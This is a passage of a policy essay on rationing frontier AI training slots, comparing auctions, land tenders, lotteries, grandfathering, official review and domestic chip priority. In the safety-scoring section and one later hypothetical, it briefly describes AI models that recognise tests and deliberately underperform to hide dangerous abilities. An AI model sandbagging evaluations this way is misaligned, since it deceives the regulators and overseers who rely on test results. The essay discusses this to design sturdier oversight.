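The essay acknowledges other difficulties, such as deciding which runs are high-stakes and stopping developers from splitting a large run into small ones. The proposal would rely on random audits and rising penalties, meant to make complying a better option than cheating.

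### A contest in which everyone pays

Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose something different again: companies compete by spending money on safety. (This is Zora Che, a computer scientist, and not the economist of 1993.) The proposal concerns permission to release a model and has no limit on the number of approvals. It works in four steps:

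1. The regulator announces a minimum level of compliance, a deadline for submitting models and a premium, such as a tax credit or faster release.
2. Each company decides how much to spend on making its model compliant, and submits it.
3. The regulator rejects models below the minimum and clears all the others for release.
4. It pairs the cleared models at random, and the more compliant model in each pair earns the premium.

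Economists call this an all-pay auction because losers don't get their bids back. But a losing company has still spent the money on making its model safer, and it can still release that model. If companies were competing for two training slots instead, the losers' safety preparation would go unused because they would have no training run.

Under a plain minimum standard, a company spends exactly p, the cost of meeting it. With the premium, the best amount to spend is

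b = p + vF(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz,

where v is what the premium is worth to the company and F(v) is the share of companies that value it less. Suppose those values are spread evenly between nothing and $1 billion. A company that values the premium at $0.8 billion then spends $320 million more than the minimum requires. One that values it at $0.4 billion spends an extra $80 million.

Bornstein and colleagues prove that each participating company does best by spending more than p, provided the others follow the same formula. The proof assumes that a single number can describe compliance, that higher compliance always costs more, and that the companies and the regulator test models on the same kind of data. It therefore shows that companies will pay for higher scores, but whether the models become safer depends on the test.

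The paper reports that the contest raises spending on compliance by 20% and the share of companies that would find it worthwhile to submit a model by 15%. Both figures come from calculations with invented companies, whose values follow one of two standard probability distributions. The gain in participation almost disappears when compliance is very cheap or very expensive.

Both comparisons are with a minimum standard that offers no premium, so some of the gain in participation comes from the regulator offering more. A flat subsidy would presumably attract extra companies too. The more useful part of the result is the incentive to exceed the minimum, which a flat subsidy would not provide.

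The only AI models the researchers trained were small image classifiers that guessed the gender of people in photographs. They used these to check that compliance costs money. As they raised the minority group's share of the training data from 5% to 50%, a measure of unequal treatment fell from 22.6 to 9.4. This supports the assumption about cost for one kind of fairness, but it is little help in judging how much a developer would have to spend to make a frontier model less dangerous.

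### The competition for federal land

The US government has been running tenders since 2025 that offer federal land for AI data centres. These tenders show what officials reward when AI companies want something from the government, though they do not ration training.

President Biden started the programme with an executive order in January 2025. A company leasing a site for a frontier data centre had to buy enough new clean power to match its use hour by hour, according to PolicyRisk's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). President Trump revoked that order in July. His replacement order offers financial help to projects that need more than 100 megawatts and directs agencies to shorten environmental reviews, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025).

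The Department of Energy then invited bids for four sites that had served nuclear research or weapons production.

| Site | Call for bids | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | September 2025 | No winner apparently announced |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | September 2025 | Amentum chosen in July 2026 to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data centre |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | October 2025 | Bids received and turned down for now |
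| Paducah, Kentucky | November 2025 | Brookfield chosen by July 2026 for a 1.8-gigawatt data centre, with NextEra to supply power |

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) lists technological readiness, financial viability and detailed plans for getting permits as the criteria for Idaho. It also gives priority to projects with innovative energy sources, such as advanced reactors, but doesn't give weights for the criteria. Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects* reports that officials at a meeting for bidders stressed rapid deployment above almost everything else. After the first deadline, Idaho would take further applications on a rolling basis, which makes the later stage more like a queue.

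None of these criteria concerns the safety of AI models, and it is hard to see how they could. *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that Brookfield, the investment firm that will develop and operate the Paducah site, was still looking for tenants when the department announced its selection. Brookfield cannot promise how tenants it has not yet found will test their models. To get such promises, the government would have to make Brookfield put them into every tenant's contract, or hold a competition among AI developers instead.

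Some checks happen after the government chooses a winner. NNSA (2026), the nuclear-weapons agency that runs Savannah River, says Amentum's lease still depends on negotiations, permits, and safety and security evaluations. At that stage the government is dealing with one company, and would have to start again if that company failed.

The armed forces use slightly different rules. In October 2025, the Air Force invited bids for land on five bases, for projects worth more than $500 million that need at least 100 megawatts, MeriTalk reported. By law, the rent must be at least the market value, according to the Department of the Air Force. If a developer builds its own power source, the base gets first claim on the electricity during a grid failure, according to Arnold Air Force Base's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*. This condition is clear and checkable, and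 it protects the base's own interest. In March 2026, the Army chose two companies for exclusive talks about sites in Texas and Utah, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers*.

Nobody can yet judge whether the winners will keep their promises, because none of the four energy sites had a working data centre by late summer 2026. In August the department was still trying to complete the leases for Paducah and Portsmouth, an Ohio site outside the original four. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department had set Oak Ridge aside to concentrate on those two sites and gave no other reason. Companies that had prepared bids for Oak Ridge got nothing for their work, which may make them less willing to prepare thorough bids next time.

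The Paducah timetable already looks uncertain. In *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), the U.S. Department of Energy expects construction to finish in 2031 and promises more generation and storage than the site needs. In a fact sheet from the same week, *Paducah American Energy Hub* (2026), NextEra Energy Resources says the data centre could open as early as 2028 but the gas plant no earlier than 2032. The data centre could therefore run for four years before its main power source was ready, with batteries on site that store electricity but don't generate it.

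RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* found that nearly all the Energy Department and military sites it examined lack the power for a gigawatt data centre. It recommends formal guidelines on who bears the risks of these projects and who is responsible for security. It would have been better to write those guidelines before choosing partners.

For training slots, the worst feature to copy would be the emphasis on speed. A formula that gives points for being ready soonest rewards applicants for being first, just as a queue does, but requires more paperwork.

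### What a score can rest on

When a safety score decides who gets a slot, bidders have a reason to game it. Suppose B can make its run look as if it carries 2 risk points instead of 5. Its best score rises from 4 to 7, which beats D's 6, so A and B win. Each pays $8 billion to match D's score. The net benefit falls from $14 billion to $12 billion, but the government's income rises from $11 billion to $16 billion. Officials who looked only at the scores and the income would therefore think the tender had gone unusually well.

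B gains only $1 billion from this, because it pays $8 billion for a slot worth $9 billion. A fine of slightly more than $5 billion would deter it even if officials had only a one-in-five chance of finding out.

Honest mistakes matter too, and fines won't prevent them. If officials' estimates of each developer's risk are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, B will outscore D about 24% of the time, even if both are honest.

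Officials should give poor risk estimates less weight. In the example, the developers' true risks have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A statistician who knew this would count only 1.5²/(1.5² + 2²), or 36%, of any measured difference in risk between two developers. The true difference of 4 points between B and D would then typically count as about 1.4 points. That is worth less than the extra $2 billion that B places on a slot compared with D, so B would usually win. With measurements this poor, a well-designed tender gives nearly the same result as a price auction and may not be worth the effort.

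Safety is harder to measure in frontier models. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites evidence that these models can recognise some tests and deliberately underperform on them, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that hides a dangerous ability scores better than one that reveals it, so a developer may benefit from sandbagging without intending it. When officials allocate a training slot, they can test only the developer's earlier models, because the new one has not been trained yet.

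Borrowing from bank regulation, Mehta proposes three measures for AI systems that companies use internally. One estimates how much damage a model could do by multiplying its training compute by factors for its autonomy and its reach. Another, the Alignment Robustness Score, measures how consistently a model behaves safely under hostile prompts and on long tasks. The score is useful for finding ordinary weaknesses, but an unsafe model that could tell it was being tested might still do very well.

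The remaining measure counts the hours that experts spend attacking a model, weighted by the experts' independence and access. Full access to the model's internals has a weight of 1, and access like a customer's has a weight of 0.2. So 2,000 hours from an independent team with customer access count as 400, less than 500 hours from an equally independent team with full access. Mehta calls the weights placeholders and warns that a heavily tested model is not always safer. The approach still suits a tender quite well, because officials can verify hours and access. They would have to discount repeated attempts at the same attack, as Mehta suggests, or developers would buy repetitive testing to raise their scores.

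For training slots, most of the score should probably rest on facts about the developer, which a model cannot disguise. Inspectors can try to break into the developer's data centre, and check how accurate its past capability forecasts were and whether it kept its promises in earlier tenders. Its accident record matters too, but scoring accidents directly would punish developers for reporting them, so it would be better to deduct points only for those that auditors find and the developer did not report.

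A newcomer has no safety record. Giving it an average score on the items that depend on one, and asking for more outside testing in return, seems fairer than assuming it is either safe or dangerous.

Officials should publish the formula so that it can influence how developers prepare, but withhold the test questions, which developers could train a model to answer. The formula should also avoid sudden jumps. If a developer's multiplier fell from 1.5 to 0.8 on reaching some threshold, developers just below it would have a strong incentive to cross it by any means, and those already above it would have little reason to keep improving. For a similar reason, Mehta would base safety requirements mainly on measurements over a recent period, but would let a single alarming test result tighten them immediately.

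### Promises after the award

Tenders usually reward promises, and a bidder has less reason to keep them once it has won. In Sweden, phone companies won 3G licences largely by promising wide and fast coverage, then missed their deadline for building the networks. Telia, the former state telephone company, lost the contest but still entered the market by sharing a network with one of the winners.

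A has a similar temptation. It won its slot for $6 billion by promising full preparation. Suppose it then finds that each month of delay costs $0.4 billion, perhaps because a rival is about to release a new model. Starting five months early would save it $2 billion but raise its risk from 2 points to 5.

Officials can prevent this by charging each developer upfront as if it will do only the bare preparation, then refunding the difference once auditors confirm that it has done the work it promised. With bare preparation, A would have had to pay $9 billion to match the losing score of 4, so the government could collect that amount at the award and return $3 billion after the audit. D would pay $7 billion and get back $2 billion. A developer that keeps its word pays the same in total as before.

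This works like a bond whose size is set by the scoring formula, and how well it works depends on the auditors. A would gain $2 billion by breaking its promise and lose $3 billion if caught, so the auditors have to catch it more than two times in three to deter it. If they would catch it only one time in three, the sum at stake has to be above $6 billion. Audits at random times help because the developer cannot prepare for them, but the auditors need real access to staff and computers.

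A should lose its money if it goes ahead with a run without doing the promised work. As with deposits, it should not lose money for stopping or delaying a run that turns out to be dangerous.

Staged approval lets the government keep some leverage over a developer. Officials could let A use a tenth of its planned compute, then check the promised safeguards and the model's abilities before allowing more. Savannah River's phased lease could give the government similar leverage. Each stage could also delay an honest developer, so the checks need deadlines. If a check is late, the developer should get more time on its permit instead of automatic permission to move to the next stage.

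The harshest remedy is to take the slot away, but officials may find that hard to do. If A runs with 5 risk points alongside D, the net benefit is $11 billion. If officials give A's slot to C, which prepares fully, the net benefit is $10 billion. Letting A continue looks better than replacing it even after A has broken its promise, and A can work this out in advance.

A penalty in the next tender is easier to carry out. Officials could announce beforehand that they will deduct 3 points from any developer that breaks a promise. If the same four developers bid again, A's best score would fall from 8 to 5, which still beats B and C. A would still win a slot, but it would pay $9 billion instead of $6 billion.

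## Lotteries, past use and official judgement

A government that distrusts filing dates, bids and safety scores can instead allocate slots by lottery, favour companies that already train large models, or let officials decide.

### Drawing lots

In a lottery, every application that meets the safety floor by the closing date has the same chance, so applicants gain nothing by filing first. Officials also don't have to compare safety plans. A lottery is therefore most attractive when the applicants look much the same, or when officials measure risk so badly that a ranking would be mostly noise.

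In the four-developer example, each developer has an even chance of a slot. The average net benefit of a draw is $5 billion after bare preparation and $11 billion after full preparation. With full preparation, a single draw yields $14 billion if A and D win but only $8 billion if B and C do.

As with an auction, officials can hold the draw before or after developers do the safety work. If they hold it after, each developer has to spend months preparing for an equal chance of a slot, and will be tempted to do the least that qualifies. Holding the draw first avoids this.

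However, an early draw makes it cheap to enter, which attracts more entries. Suppose a slot is worth $10 billion and an application costs $10 million. Adding an entry is worthwhile until there are about 1,000, when applicants will together have spent the slot's full value on applications. Developers can use front companies to get around a limit of one entry each, as they can in a queue. If C enters five times this way while A, B and D enter once each, its chance of getting at least one slot rises from 50% to 89%.

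### The mobile-telephone lotteries

The United States tried this in the 1980s with licences for cellular telephone networks. The FCC, which regulates American airwaves, began by comparing applicants in hearings, then switched to lotteries in May 1984 for all but the 30 largest markets. Gregson, in *Cellular licenses*, gives the number of applications in each round:

| Markets, by size | What applicants expected | Applications |
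|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | Hearing | Nearly 200 |
| 31–60 | Hearing | More than 350 |
| 61–90 | Hearing | More than 550 |
| 91–120 | Lottery | More than 5,100 |
| Remaining cities (1986) | Lottery | More than 37,000 |

Applications rose ninefold between the third and fourth rounds, when applicants first knew that a lottery would pick the winners. Interest was already growing, but both rounds covered 30 markets, whereas the last round covered many more. In late 1985 the FCC said it would set dates for the next lotteries once it had found somewhere to store the applications, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The FCC voted to speed up cellular licensing* (1985).

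The lottery rules allowed each citizen only one entry per market and required applicants to show that they had the money and the engineering to build a network, but firms known as application mills produced the necessary documents in bulk. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett, 1998) counts nearly 400,000 applications for 1,408 licences and estimates that applicants wasted between $500 million and $1 billion, or roughly $1,250 to $2,500 per application.

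Applicants also pooled their chances by agreeing that whoever won would give the others small stakes. An administrative judge called one set of linked rural applications "a massive scam", but the FCC later overruled the judge and granted 19 of the applications, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC Grants RSA Permits Once Called Lottery Scam*.

Many lottery winners, among them a plumber and a welder, never meant to build anything. The FCC required them to build before they could sell, so McCaw Cellular, a small company trying to assemble a national network, paid for the construction in return for a share and bought the rest later. The FCC eventually dropped the requirement. According to *McCaw's mark* (Gregson, 2001), licences that had sold for less than $5 per resident of the area they covered cost $250 per resident by 1989. The economist Paul Milgrom, quoted in a paper from Penn State, blames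 the lotteries of small licences for delaying nationwide service.

A lottery for training approvals would attract fewer speculators, because firms that sell ready-made applications cannot supply a frontier data centre. But if the draw comes before the safety work, officials will not yet have checked most of the minimum safety requirements. They could ask entrants for things that are hard to fake and useful whether or not they win, such as a secured data centre and test results for earlier models, and leave safety work specific to the training run until after the draw.

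They should also forbid resale. In the example, trading would move the slots to A and B, for a net benefit of $12 billion after full preparation. That is slightly better than the average draw, but the chance of selling a slot for billions would attract people with no plan to train a model.

A lottery makes planning difficult, even for honest applicants. A developer that has ordered chips and power years ahead, and has an even chance in each yearly draw, has a one-in-sixteen chance of losing four draws in a row. Officials could promise a slot to anyone who has lost several times, but developers would then enter draws long before they had a training run to carry out. A lottery also gives B, the riskiest of the four developers, the same chance as D, the safest.

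### Allocation by past use

In the simplest form of grandfathering,

allowance = γ × past use,

where γ is a fraction below 1 that the government can reduce over time. Nobody has to shut down a working business when the cap arrives, and the companies most able to block the law have less reason to fight it. This is largely why carbon markets began with free permits. Research that Bornstein and Bedi cite finds that grandfathering does reduce emissions, but gives companies less reason to invest in efficient technology.

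Free permits are valuable to the companies that receive them. In the early years of the European Union's carbon market, power companies got most of their permits free. They raised electricity prices anyway, because each permit they used was one they could have sold, and they kept the extra revenue.

Allocating permits by past use could reward AI companies for buying chips before the cap starts and running them on useless work just to have them counted. Suppose one permit covers one chip for a year and sells for $10,000, and each chip in use during the reference year earns a company 0.8 permits a year for five years. Those permits are worth $40,000, more than the $30,000 that Bornstein and Bedi give as the price of an Nvidia H100 chip.

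There is some evidence that AI companies respond to an expected rule this way. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared tighter American export controls. The controls came in October, and a month later Tencent said it had enough chips for at least a couple more generations of its main AI model. These companies were buying ahead of a ban rather than trying to establish a record of past use, and the success of ChatGPT would have increased their orders anyway. Still, the episode suggests that companies can bring forward billions of dollars of purchases within months.

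If a government counted past training runs instead of chips, the rush could itself be dangerous. Suppose all four developers in the example start a run after bare preparation, to have it on record before the reference date. Those runs carry 22 risk points, compared with 10 after full preparation, so the expected cost of accidents rises by $12 billion before the cap begins.

The usual remedy is to choose a reference date that has already passed. American fisheries regulators, who face the same problem when they divide a catch, announce a "control date" early and warn boat owners that catches after that date may not count. This works only if companies believe that officials will not use a later date next time, as is also true of ranking developers by when their data centres first drew power.

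### A formula for free AI allowances

Bornstein and Bedi propose free allowances for AI, but reject grandfathering in favour of benchmarking, which compares each company with an efficiency standard. Their scheme covers only inference (running a finished model to answer customers). They consider a cap on training too harsh and too damaging to research, and argue that inference earns most of the revenue and causes an outsized share of the emissions they want to reduce.

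A company's yearly allowance, in units of power, is

A = O × B × C,

where O is its output in computing operations, B the power that an efficient company would need per operation, and C an adjustment that is normally 1. Officials could lower C for a company that broke the rules or abused a monopoly.

Suppose two companies each produce 100 units of output and B is 0.9, so each receives 90 allowances. The efficient company needs 0.8 allowances per unit, or 80 in total, and can sell 10. The other needs 1.0 per unit, or 100 in total, and has to buy 10. Small, efficient companies would therefore earn money by selling allowances to large, wasteful ones.

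The allowances are free because Bornstein and Bedi fear "AI leakage", in which companies move abroad to avoid paying for them. That concern is reasonable for inference, where every company gets some allowance. It is a weaker reason to give away training slots, because the developers most likely to leave are those that get no slot.

Bornstein and Bedi also prove that the scheme reduces computing. In their model a company chooses the number of operations, x, to maximise

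−x^(−k) − ax,

where a is the cost of an operation and k measures how quickly extra computing improves performance. The best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If allowances trade at a price of b per operation, each operation also uses up something that the company could have sold, and the best choice falls to (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)). With k = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.03, it falls from 10 to 5.

But the proof assumes the company's allowance is fixed, while under the formula it rises with output. If officials update output every year, a company exactly as efficient as the benchmark receives an allowance next year for every operation it performs now. At an interest rate of about 5%, using an allowance then costs only a twentieth of its price, and the company's best choice is about 9.3 instead of 5. The scheme still rewards efficiency, but it hardly limits the total. The EU's version, which uses a two-year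 average and adjusts only for changes of 15%, would weaken this effect but not remove it.

A more basic limitation, for a government worried about dangerous models, is that the proposal does not cover training or a company's use of AI in its own research, the two activities that advocates of pacing most want to slow down. Bornstein and Bedi did not design it for that purpose, so the omission is not a flaw in the scheme, but it is a reason not to adopt it for safety.

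### Equal shares

Bornstein and Bedi reject dividing the total equally among companies, although it sounds fairer than rewarding past use. They argue that OpenAI, with hundreds of millions of users, would get the same allowance as a small company like Harvey AI and would have to turn customers away.

Dividing training compute equally may leave every company with too little to train a large model. Bornstein and Bedi put the computing needed for a state-of-the-art model at close to 10^27 operations. A yearly cap of 5 × 10^27 would be enough for five such models, but split equally among 50 companies it would give each 10^26, a tenth of what one model needs. A government that wants to prevent large runs can ban them openly instead.

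If companies may trade their shares, a few developers will buy enough to train, much like an auction in which the other companies collect the money. People would then register companies just to receive a share. Saving shares for later years, which Bornstein and Bedi allow, is riskier for training than for inference. A developer could do no large runs for nine years and a full-size run in the tenth, or several developers could use their savings in the same year.

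### Leaving the choice to officials

Public computing centres already ration AI chips by judging applicants. EuroHPC, a joint body of the European Union and its partner countries, owns supercomputers that researchers and companies can apply to use. In 2025 and 2026, it served some applicants, mainly those with small requests, in order of arrival and chose others, mainly those with large requests, through competitive review.

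That division is sensible because a few hours of computing are not worth racing for, while a large allocation justifies the reviewers' time. Competitive review is also fairly safe for large allocations because no single decision matters much. An applicant that loses can improve its proposal and try again, or rent chips elsewhere, and a winner's allocation soon runs out. None of this would hold if applicants were competing for one of only two training slots. The reviewers also judge whether a project is worthwhile and technically ready, which is easier than judging whether it might cause a disaster.

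*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts, recommends insulating public computing programmes from industry lobbying, partly because public investment can strengthen the companies that already dominate AI. It also suggests attaching conditions to access. A public computing centre could use these conditions to require safety tests, though it would have little influence over a developer with its own chips.

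American broadcasting is an example with more valuable permissions. From 1927 the government gave radio licences, and later television licences, to whichever applicant would best serve the "public interest". According to Hazlett, established broadcasters suggested that standard themselves and accepted regulation in return for protection from newcomers. The licences were worth a great deal, but stations paid nothing for them. Researchers later found that the system did not deliver the public-service programmes that were supposed to justify it.

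Regulators gained influence over what stations broadcast. The First Amendment barred them from giving direct orders about programmes, but a hint was often enough, because a station that ignored it might lose its licence. Broadcasters called this "regulation by raised eyebrow". A government that chose who could train the next large model would have similar power over how existing models answer political questions, and might be able to use it without making written requests.

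The hearings were also slow. Bazelon, Beider and Moore's *Where Do We Go from Here?*, a 1997 Congressional Budget Office study, found that hearings for the 30 largest cellular markets took more than two years. By the FCC's figures, hearings took 720 days on average, lotteries 412 and auctions 233. The licences differed, so the comparison is rough, but an AI developer that waited 720 days would find its planned model badly out of date.

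Nobody had to file first, so the hearings did not cause a race, but applicants competed through paperwork. Gregson reports that one company sent 240 cartons of binders, and participants remember the FCC deciding markets over a difference of a single radio mast. Brock says in *Sophisticated Economics for Complex Regulatory Reform* that the hearings could not meaningfully distinguish between largely identical applicants. If officials chose among AI safety cases this way, developers would probably write longer ones, and the extra pages might have little to do with the risk.

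Officials also have to defend their choices in court. The FCC used to prefer broadcasting applicants whose owners would run the station themselves. In 1993 a federal court ruled that this preference was arbitrary, and the FCC then froze every comparative case in progress. A similar ruling on training approvals could stop all large runs for months, or could lead a nervous government to approve every applicant.

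Kwerel and Strack (2001), in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights*, add that hearings are open to political pressure and charges of bias, which damages public trust even when the decisions are honest. They worked for the FCC, which was running auctions by then, but Hazlett and the Congressional Budget Office study also favour auctions over hearings.

The best argument for official judgement is that officials can act on facts nobody expected. Suppose they are about to award a slot to D and learn that D's latest model has been hiding its abilities in tests. Officials can postpone the award, whereas a lottery or a formula fixed a year earlier would still give D the slot. That is a good reason to let officials stop or delay an award, as long as they explain why, but a weaker reason to let them choose the winners, because the power to choose is easier to use as a favour to a particular company.

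### Putting domestic buyers first

Governments can also ration by nationality. The GAIN AI Act, which the US Senate considered in 2025, would have given American customers the first chance to buy advanced AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction': Nvidia blasts proposed US bill* (2025), a company wanting an export licence would have had to certify that:

- American customers had had the chance to buy the chips first;
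- no American orders were waiting;
- the export would not delay American orders or reduce the capacity to fill them;
- foreign buyers were not getting better prices or terms;
- foreign buyers would not use the chips to undercut American competitors abroad.

The condition about waiting orders is the most severe. During a shortage some American order is nearly always waiting, so the law could have worked as an export ban. An American company could also have blocked a foreign rival's purchase just by ordering more chips for itself. The bill's supporters spoke of helping start-ups and universities, but these conditions set no priority among American buyers, so the largest cloud companies could still have taken most of the chips.

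If chip supply is fixed for a year, a chip sold abroad is one that an American buyer cannot have that year. Nvidia said its foreign sales did not deprive American customers of anything, but that is hard to reconcile with Jensen Huang's account, a few months later, of how the company fills orders when it has too few chips. Nvidia's claim is stronger over a longer period, because foreign revenue helps pay for new capacity.

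The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators removed it amid White House opposition, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). It has not become law. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to put three other chip bills into the new defence package. These bills restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment but do not put American buyers first, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Huang told senators that week that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Senator Jim Banks, who had championed the GAIN AI Act, replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against it.

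The one possible safety benefit of domestic priority is that more chips end up where American inspectors can reach them. But it does not favour careful developers over careless ones, and it gives foreign developers a stronger reason to support chipmakers outside American control.

### The cartel objection

Any limit on training leaves the companies with permission facing fewer competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that this is the real effect of pacing, whatever its supporters intend. Large AI companies lose money because each has to keep spending to match the others. If they all slow down together, they can spend less without fear of being overtaken, while start-ups struggle with the cost of compliance.

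The article compares this with a Depression-era plan by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, to have trade associations limit competition. The plan influenced the National Recovery Administration, the agency that let industries agree on codes of conduct. The article also compares it with American railways' lobbying for laws that made them publish their rates. Publication let each railway see whether another was secretly offering discounts, which made high prices easier to maintain.

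Audits that show whether a company is keeping its safety promises could also show its rivals how fast it is progressing. Inspectors should therefore report the details to the government and publish only enough for outsiders to check that the scheme is working.

The objection is right about the incentives, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented, because a company can benefit from a rule that is also good for the public. How much of the benefit goes to incumbents depends heavily on the allocation rule. Grandfathering gives them nearly all of it, since a newcomer with no past use gets nothing however small γ becomes, while an auction recovers much of it for the public.

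American antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle for companies that want to slow down by private agreement. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight says courts treat some agreements between competitors, including bare limits on output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A promise by AI companies to build new models more slowly could look very much like a limit on output. Holland & Knight expects a court to be more lenient if companies invest in safety research together while each sets its own timetable, but the companies would then lose most of the coordinated slowdown.

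Good intentions and informal support from officials are weak defences in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1940 the Court ruled against oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support prices, and rejected their defence that federal officials had known of the scheme and gone along with it. AI companies would therefore be unwise to rely on encouragement from the White House. They would need a law that exempts specific kinds of agreement from antitrust rules, or one that sets the limit itself.

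If Congress sets the limit, companies that obey it are not conspiring. But a legal cap could protect incumbents better than a private cartel, because private cartels tend to collapse when a member cheats or a newcomer enters, and the government would prevent both. Supporters of a cap therefore still need to answer the cartel objection after solving the antitrust problem.

One answer is to reserve some slots for newcomers. In the four-developer example, reserving one of the two slots does not reduce the best available net benefit if the only newcomer is A or D. If the only newcomer is B or C, that benefit falls from $14 billion to $12 billion, assuming full preparation. That loss may be reasonable to let new developers in, provided the newcomer meets the same safety floor as everyone else.

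Deciding who counts as new is harder. When the FCC reserved mobile licences for small businesses in the 1990s, its rules let large companies supply up to 85% of a bidder's capital. Rivals complained that the winners were fronts. Bazelon and colleagues point out that without this money the small companies would have paid less and been less able to build networks. An AI start-up can hardly pay for a frontier run without a rich backer either. Officials should probably allow outside money but exclude any company whose backer already has a slot and can influence its decisions or use its model on special terms.

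The other answer is to reallocate regularly. Slots that cover a single run are reallocated automatically. With computing allowances, the government could cut each incumbent's free share by 10% a year and open the amount cut to all applicants, which would free about 41% of the original total after five years. It must not recalculate shares from recent use, because incumbents would then run their chips harder to protect their allocation. Incumbents will also lobby to stop the cuts, so the law should set the schedule before anyone receives an allowance.
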